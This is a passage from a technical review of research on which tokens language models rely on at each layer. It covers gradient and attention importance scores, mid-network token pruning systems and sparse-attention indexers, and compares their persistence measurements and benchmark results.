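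In the same study, Jiang and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the importance ranking of tokens at each layer with the ranking at the next. A value of 0.5 means that a quarter of all token pairs swap order. In Qwen3-VL, the rankings became stable only after about a third of the network, and in the hybrid model they stayed inconsistent throughout. Reliance can therefore be sparse at each layer even if the important tokens change from one layer to the next. The near-zero overlaps in *TOPS* suggest the same for images.

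*Kascade* (2025) seems to show the opposite for text. It takes the 256 positions that receive the most attention at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measures how much of another layer's attention they capture, as a share of what that layer's own top 256 capture. For most nearby layers, the share was above 98%. Yet, as described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that the top 256 tokens from layer 3 of a similar model included less than 20% of those that later layers chose.

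These results can both be right. *Kascade* compares nearby layers, and its prompts averaged 2,300 tokens, so 256 positions are about 11% of the prompt. Yang and colleagues used prompts of 100,000 tokens, where 256 positions are about 0.3%. The studies also measure overlap differently, since one measures shared attention and the other shared tokens. If an attention sink receives 95% of the attention captured by each layer's top 256 positions, two layers with only the sink in common will still share at least 95% of that attention, even though their other 255 positions differ. A study of persistence should report both shared attention and shared tokens, excluding the sink.

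*Adaptive Layer Selection for Layer-Wise Token Pruning in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that attention is spread fairly evenly across tokens in early layers and settles on a fixed subset in later ones, which fits most of these findings. It also reports that early layers can't reliably locate the tokens needed for harder tasks. If so, Tao and colleagues' second conclusion may hold for deep layers but not for shallow ones, where it would be most useful.

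Scores in deep layers can also be uniformly low rather than sparse. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) measured how much information each image token contributed in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The differences between tokens began to shrink at the ninth layer, and by the sixteenth, every image token contributed almost nothing. Measured sparsity would be complete under a fixed cutoff, but it could be near zero under the 10% rule applied to the image tokens alone, because their scores are so similar. Neither result would mean that the model relied on a few important parts of the image.

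One of the clearest measurements of concentration, by Masud and Parvez, concerns training rather than prompts. Their scores, described earlier, measure how much fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the likelihood of each token in that advice. In Llama, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 9.6% of the total score and the top 5% for 32.4%. Qwen's figures were similar, with the top 5% accounting for 31.2%. The Gini coefficient was 0.71 for Llama and 0.73 for Qwen.

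They also tested the ranking by training new models without the loss on the top 40% of tokens, leaving the text unchanged. For a small Llama model, the rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions fell from 8.6% to 0.4%. Leaving out the loss on a random 40% gave 8.0%. The high-scoring tokens therefore mattered to what the model learned, although they also accounted for more of the training loss than random ones. Because the test left out the loss on 40% of tokens, it doesn't show that the top 5% would have been enough. The scores cover the whole network at once, so they don't show how concentration changes from layer to layer.

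### Newer and larger models

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* maps gradient times activation in Llama-3.1-70B, which seems to be the largest model with published maps of this kind. The target is the log-odds of "HIGH" against "LOW" when the model rates a patient's risk of diabetes. At layer 0, high scores are scattered over tokens such as "diabetes", "glucose" and "148". At layer 29, different tokens are important and the size of their scores has changed. At layer 79, almost no high scores remain.

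That last result would be expected whatever the model relied on, because layer 79 is the last of 80 and signed scores taken after the final block are close to zero at every position. The paper's discussion describes a shift from scattered to concentrated scores across all the patients, but the published maps cover only one patient, with two versions of the prompt, and the paper gives no numerical measure of sparsity.

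*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) includes integrated gradients maps for individual prompts in Llama and Qwen 3 models. It also includes maps of residual erasure, which erases the vector at one position and layer and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) replaces the erased vector with the average vector at that layer over a set of mathematics problems. Erasure shows the last layer at which a position still matters, without assuming that the model responds linearly.

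Erasure would be a good check on Tao and colleagues' map because it can confirm that a position with a low score is dispensable from that layer on. Finding out whether the word was ever needed would still require removing it from the input.

No published study seems to report both a layer-by-layer sparsity curve for gradient times activation and an overlap statistic for a model newer than Llama 2. The closest figures for a newer model are Rahimi and colleagues' position profiles for Llama-3-8B, which come from a related method applied to ten-word windows. Measuring both on a newer model wouldn't take much compute.

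## Dropping low-scored tokens partway through the network

Deleting a low-scored token's vector partway through the network directly tests whether later layers need that token. If no layer after layer 10 uses the token, deleting its vector there should barely affect the model's performance, but the deletion should harm performance if the token becomes important again at layer 18. Unlike removing words from the prompt, this test lets the early layers read every token first.

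A model can also pass this test for reasons unrelated to the scores. Just before the output, the next-token prediction depends only on the last position, so any ranking that keeps that position would do well. Passing is evidence for the scores only if deleting the same number of tokens by some other rule harms the prediction more.

### Predicting the score without a backward pass

A backward pass starts from the output, so computing gradient scores while answering a question would require running every layer on every token before finding out which tokens could have been skipped. Tao and colleagues avoid this by adding a small module at each of ten layers to predict a token's gradient score from its vector at that layer. The modules are trained to match the real scores, which can be computed during training because backward passes are possible then.

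The modules learn from two losses. The first is the mean squared error between the predicted and real scores. The second penalises pairs of tokens that the module puts in the wrong order, because pruning uses only the order. Suppose three tokens have real scores of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.04, and the module predicts 0.90, 0.04 and 0.05. The mean squared error is below 0.0001, but a system that drops the lowest-scored token would drop the second token instead of the third.

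Each stage keeps 90% of the tokens that reach it, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens shrinks to 900, then 810, and after ten stages to about 350. Dropping these tokens reduces the arithmetic by 33% to 47% and makes the model up to 1.75 times as fast. The arithmetic falls by less than 65%, the share of tokens dropped by the end, because the earlier layers still process most of the prompt.

The system always keeps the first four tokens and the most recent 10%. If that 10% refers to the original prompt, more than a quarter of the tokens left at the end are kept for their position, regardless of score.

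### What the pruning cost

The table shows average scores with all tokens and with 35% of them left after the last stage. LongBench is a set of tasks on long texts, such as answering questions about documents and summarizing them.

| Test | Model | All tokens | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight short tasks | Llama2-7B | 58.62 | 59.88 |
| Eight short tasks | Mistral-7B | 71.39 | 71.24 |
| Eight short tasks | BLOOM-7B | 54.03 | 53.90 |
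| LongBench | Mistral-7B | 42.34 | 39.82 |

On the short tasks, pruning barely changed the scores of two models and raised the third's by 1.26 points. That improvement might come from removing distracting tokens or from noise, so a difference of about a point is weak evidence in either direction. On LongBench, pruning lowered the score by 2.5 points, while milder pruning lowered it by only 1.4 points, to 40.98.

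Causal masking may explain part of the LongBench loss. When a question comes after a document, the vectors of the document's tokens contain no information about the question, so scores computed from these vectors can't reflect how relevant each token is to it.

Tao and colleagues also found that pruning does the most harm in early layers. This fits the blocking experiments by Geva and colleagues, in which information from the subject of a sentence reached the last position only in the middle and upper layers. Tao's finding also weakens the claim that tokens which are unimportant early on stay unimportant, because early layers are where pruning based on that claim would save the most computation.

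The gradual schedule makes the test easier to pass. The first stage deletes only the lowest 10%, so the results don't show whether the model could also have done without the next 40% from that layer on. Each later stage scores the surviving tokens again, so a token could rank in the bottom half at the first stage, rise at the third and survive to the end, and the system would still work well.

### How much the gradient scores contributed

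To see what the gradient scores added, Tao and colleagues trained a version of the system without gradient supervision. It averaged 65.93 over four tasks, compared with 66.82 for the full system. The gradient scores therefore added 0.89 points, less than the unexplained gain for Llama2-7B on the short tasks.

Most of the system's success thus didn't depend on learning gradient scores. The results are good evidence that many vectors become redundant partway through the network, but much weaker evidence that gradient times activation is the way to find them. The 0.89 points measure the value of predicted scores, and the real scores might select better tokens. But computing the real scores would lose the speed that pruning is meant to provide.

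### Pruning by attention

Years earlier, researchers were already using attention to choose which vectors to delete inside language models. In *PoWER-BERT*, Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) used BERT as a text classifier and noticed that the vectors at different positions grow more similar from layer to layer, which they call diffusion of information. By the final layer, they could classify the sentiment of a sentence from almost any single position, with accuracy falling by an average of only 1.2 points from 92.43%.

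Each position's score is the total attention it receives from all positions, over all heads. Training the model with a penalty on keeping vectors determines how many to keep at each layer, and the model is then retrained with that schedule. On one dataset with inputs of 256 tokens, the model kept 153 vectors after the first layer and 5 after the twelfth. In total, it processed 868 vectors instead of 3,072. Across 11 datasets, the pruned models ran 2 to 4.5 times as fast, with an accuracy loss of about one point or less.

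Goyal and colleagues also tested whether accuracy held up because attention scores selected the right vectors or because the vectors were redundant. On film-review sentences, they kept the schedule fixed and changed only the rule for choosing vectors. Accuracy was 88.3% with attention scores, 85.7% with random positions and 85.4% with the first positions. For sentences longer than 16 tokens, the figures were 87.4%, 83.4% and 83.7%, respectively. Attention scores worked best, but random selection still kept most of the accuracy. However, BERT has no causal mask, so its early positions, unlike those in a model like Llama, can collect information from the whole sentence.

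*LazyLLM* (Fu, Cho and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to models that write text. At each pruning layer, the system averages the last position's attention to each token across heads, and drops the tokens below a chosen percentile. The remaining layers skip the dropped tokens, but the selection starts again for each new word of the answer, so dropped tokens can return. The system stores each dropped token's vector at the layer where it stopped, so the token can resume from there. Fu and colleagues found this ability to bring tokens back "crucial to retain accuracy".

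A token can therefore be unnecessary at every later layer for one word of an answer but necessary for the next word. By the end of an answer, Llama 2 had processed an average of 64% of the prompt tokens in questions about several documents and 99.6% in summarization. These figures overstate how many tokens the model needed, because the system keeps a fixed share at every step even if some aren't useful. Still, a low score for the first word of a summary is a poor reason to discard a token permanently.

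Fu and colleagues compared their system with two simpler methods on Llama 2. Random removal deletes tokens before the model processes the prompt. Static pruning deletes tokens once, using attention from the first few layers.

| Task | All tokens | LazyLLM | Static pruning | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on several documents | 22.43 | 22.31 | 19.93 | 16.77 |
| Summarization | 24.65 | 24.75 | 24.59 | 24.39 |
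| Code completion | 55.18 | 53.30 | 37.51 | 44.92 |

Summarization scores barely differ between the methods, so good results on summaries alone are weak evidence that a pruning system ranks tokens well. On code, selection by early attention did worse than random removal. This may be partly because it removed more text, since its speed-up was also larger (1.84 times compared with 1.23).

The table combines the effects of two differences, because LazyLLM both chooses tokens by attention and deletes them later than random removal does. In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues isolated the effect of depth by pruning only once, at different layers. They kept between 10% and 90% of the tokens, and for a given share, pruning at a later layer consistently gave better results in both Llama 2 and XGen.

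*SlimInfer* starts pruning later. In Llama-3.1-8B, it keeps every token in the first layers, then 8,000 tokens at layer 10, 4,000 at layer 20 and 2,000 at layer 30. It selects blocks of 64 tokens by comparing their attention keys with the queries of the most recent tokens, and always keeps the first block. It moves the stored keys and values of dropped blocks to slower memory so that it can retrieve them for later words. The LongBench average fell from 48.08 to 47.65 with SlimInfer and to 47.23 with LazyLLM pruning at the same layers.

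This comparison is uneven because LazyLLM kept half of the remaining tokens at each of the three layers. With a prompt of 6,000 tokens, *SlimInfer* deletes nothing until layer 20, while LazyLLM keeps only 3,000 tokens at layer 10. The two methods keep the same number of tokens only when the prompt is about 16,000 tokens long, and LazyLLM keeps more for longer prompts.

The experiment with the answer "$278" suggests why pruning later helps. Attention from the answer to "278" in the prompt was strongest around layer 13, but the deletion that made the answer wrong happened at layer 5. *SlimInfer* varied the first pruning layer while keeping the overall amount of pruning about the same, and accuracy rose as that layer moved towards the middle of the network. On two of the three tasks, accuracy fell sharply when pruning started even later, probably because too few tokens were left in the last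 layers.

According to *Probe and Skip* (2026), LazyLLM and SlimInfer both slow down substantially because they have to recompute any pruned tokens they bring back while writing the answer. A system could avoid this recomputation if low scores persisted from one word of the answer to the next.

### Selecting tokens again at each layer

Sparse attention keeps every token's vector but limits how many each layer attends to. A token that one layer skips is still available to the next, so the method doesn't require unimportant tokens to stay unimportant in later layers. Several large models now learn during training which tokens to select.

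*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a small component called a lightning indexer. For the current token t and an earlier token s, it computes

score(t, s) = Σ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · k)

The sum runs over the indexer's heads. The model computes each query vector qⱼ and weight wⱼ from t, and the key vector k from s. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer then attends only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, about 1.6% of a 128,000-token context.

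The indexer learns from attention weights rather than gradient scores. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that the developers first freeze a model that uses full attention and train the indexer to match each layer's attention weights, summed over heads. They then train both together so the model can adapt to reading fewer tokens. The final model's quality is close to that of full attention.

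Such a model can rely on more than 1.6% of its prompt, because each layer can select different tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 61 layers, and if each selected a different set of 2,048 tokens, the last position alone could attend to about 125,000 tokens, or 98% of the context. How much of the prompt the model uses therefore depends partly on how much the selections overlap. The selected tokens also carry information collected from other tokens in earlier layers.

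That overlap matters in practice because the indexer takes up much of the time on long prompts. In *IndexCache*, Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed the indexer from some layers and made those layers reuse the last available selection. This tests whether a selection remains useful over a few layers at a time. In a 30-billion-parameter model, keeping every fourth indexer lowered the average on five long-context benchmarks from 50.2 to 43.0, while keeping the quarter that a search found to matter most gave 49.9. With only an eighth of the indexers, the average was 35.3 for regular spacing and 46.1 after a search.

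Selections therefore persist well across some layers but poorly across others. Bai and colleagues found that early layers, and layers where the network's behaviour changes, were especially sensitive to losing their own indexer. Persistence also depends on training. When they trained each remaining indexer to serve the layers that would reuse its selection, a model with a quarter of the indexers, regularly spaced, scored 50.6, against 51.0 for a comparable model with all of them.

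Direct measurements of the overlap differ. Bai and colleagues report that neighbouring layers share 70% to 100% of their selected tokens. In *Multi-layer Indexer*, Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found Jaccard indices of about 0.42 in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.26 in GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from Z.ai, which correspond to shared fractions of 59% and 41% for sets of equal size. Zan and colleagues found about 57% in their own model. The models differ, and prompt length could also matter, because two random sets of 2,048 tokens share on average half their members in a prompt of 4,096 tokens but only 1.6% in one of 128,000.

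An overlap of 41% means that a GLM-5 layer reusing its neighbour's selection misses more than half of the tokens its own indexer would have selected. But when Bai and colleagues removed every second indexer from GLM-5, its long-context average fell only from 78.4 to 78.1. They think this pattern was lucky, but a pattern found by search that kept only a quarter of the indexers still reached 78.0. Zan and colleagues offer a likely explanation. In their model, the 57% of tokens that neighbouring layers shared received about 93% of the attention, so their selections differed mainly in tokens with little weight. An attention sink could account for some of that 93%, but the benchmark scores suggest that the missed tokens were of little use.

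Developers now build models that reuse one layer's token selection in later layers. Dilbaz and colleagues report that GLM-5.2 runs an indexer at every fourth layer, and *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes layers in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that inherit an earlier selection. Both models select again after a few layers, so a selection only has to stay useful for that long. This is a much weaker requirement than the one for dropping a token, which must stay unimportant for the rest of the network.

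### Tokens that the model never reads

Deleting a token from the prompt also removes the information that other positions would have received from it, whereas deleting its vector at layer 20 leaves in place what they received in earlier layers, as with "owned" in the prompt about Beats Music.

Raiyan and colleagues found that this second kind of deletion hurts some tasks far more than others. They tested five models, keeping only the top-scored half of each prompt. With one of their two scoring methods, sentiment classification accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 3.2 points. The success rate on mathematics problems fell by 43 to 69 points, depending on the model and the scoring method.

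Their controls help separate how well the method ranks tokens from how redundant the text is. The table shows results for OpenAI's o3-mini with the same scoring method. They removed half of the tokens for sentiment and a fifth for mathematics.

| Tokens removed | Sentiment | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Lowest-scored | 93.2% | 72.4% |
| Random | 88.6% | 37.3% |
| Highest-scored | 62.6% | 4.0% |

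The ranking is clearly informative in both tasks, although the scores come from a small BERT model rather than o3-mini. But a random half of a review is usually enough to tell whether it is positive, while even the lowest-scored fifth of a mathematics problem contains words that the model needs. Question answering also held up when many tokens were deleted. Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the test questions were in the models' training data, but acknowledge that general knowledge or clues in the answer choices could also explain the result.

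They also give a mathematical reason why low scores don't make a group of tokens safe to delete. If deleting any single token does harm of at most C times its score, and each pair of deleted tokens adds at most γ of extra harm, then deleting q tokens does harm of at most

C × (sum of their scores) + γ × q(q − 1)/2

The second term grows with the number of pairs among the deleted tokens, which is 190 for 20 tokens and 780 for 40. Choosing the lowest-scored tokens minimises the first term but not the second. A mathematics problem, where one number is useless without another, would have a large γ. Raiyan and colleagues didn't estimate C or γ for any model, so the formula explains the pattern but doesn't predict where pruning becomes unsafe.

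The experiments on reusing selections show the opposite pattern. When Bai and colleagues kept every fourth indexer, the long-context average fell by 7.2 points, but the average on general and reasoning tests, including competition mathematics, fell by only 0.8 points. One reason is that other layers could still read the excluded tokens. Another is that a mathematics problem usually has far fewer than 2,048 tokens, so the limit excludes nothing until the model has written a long solution.

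The steep losses in mathematics therefore don't show that a model needs every word of a problem at every depth. It might need the vectors for "30 items" and "$4 each" at layer 5 but not at layer 25. Researchers could test this by deleting the same tokens from the same problems at several depths, starting with the prompt itself, and comparing the results with random deletions at each depth.
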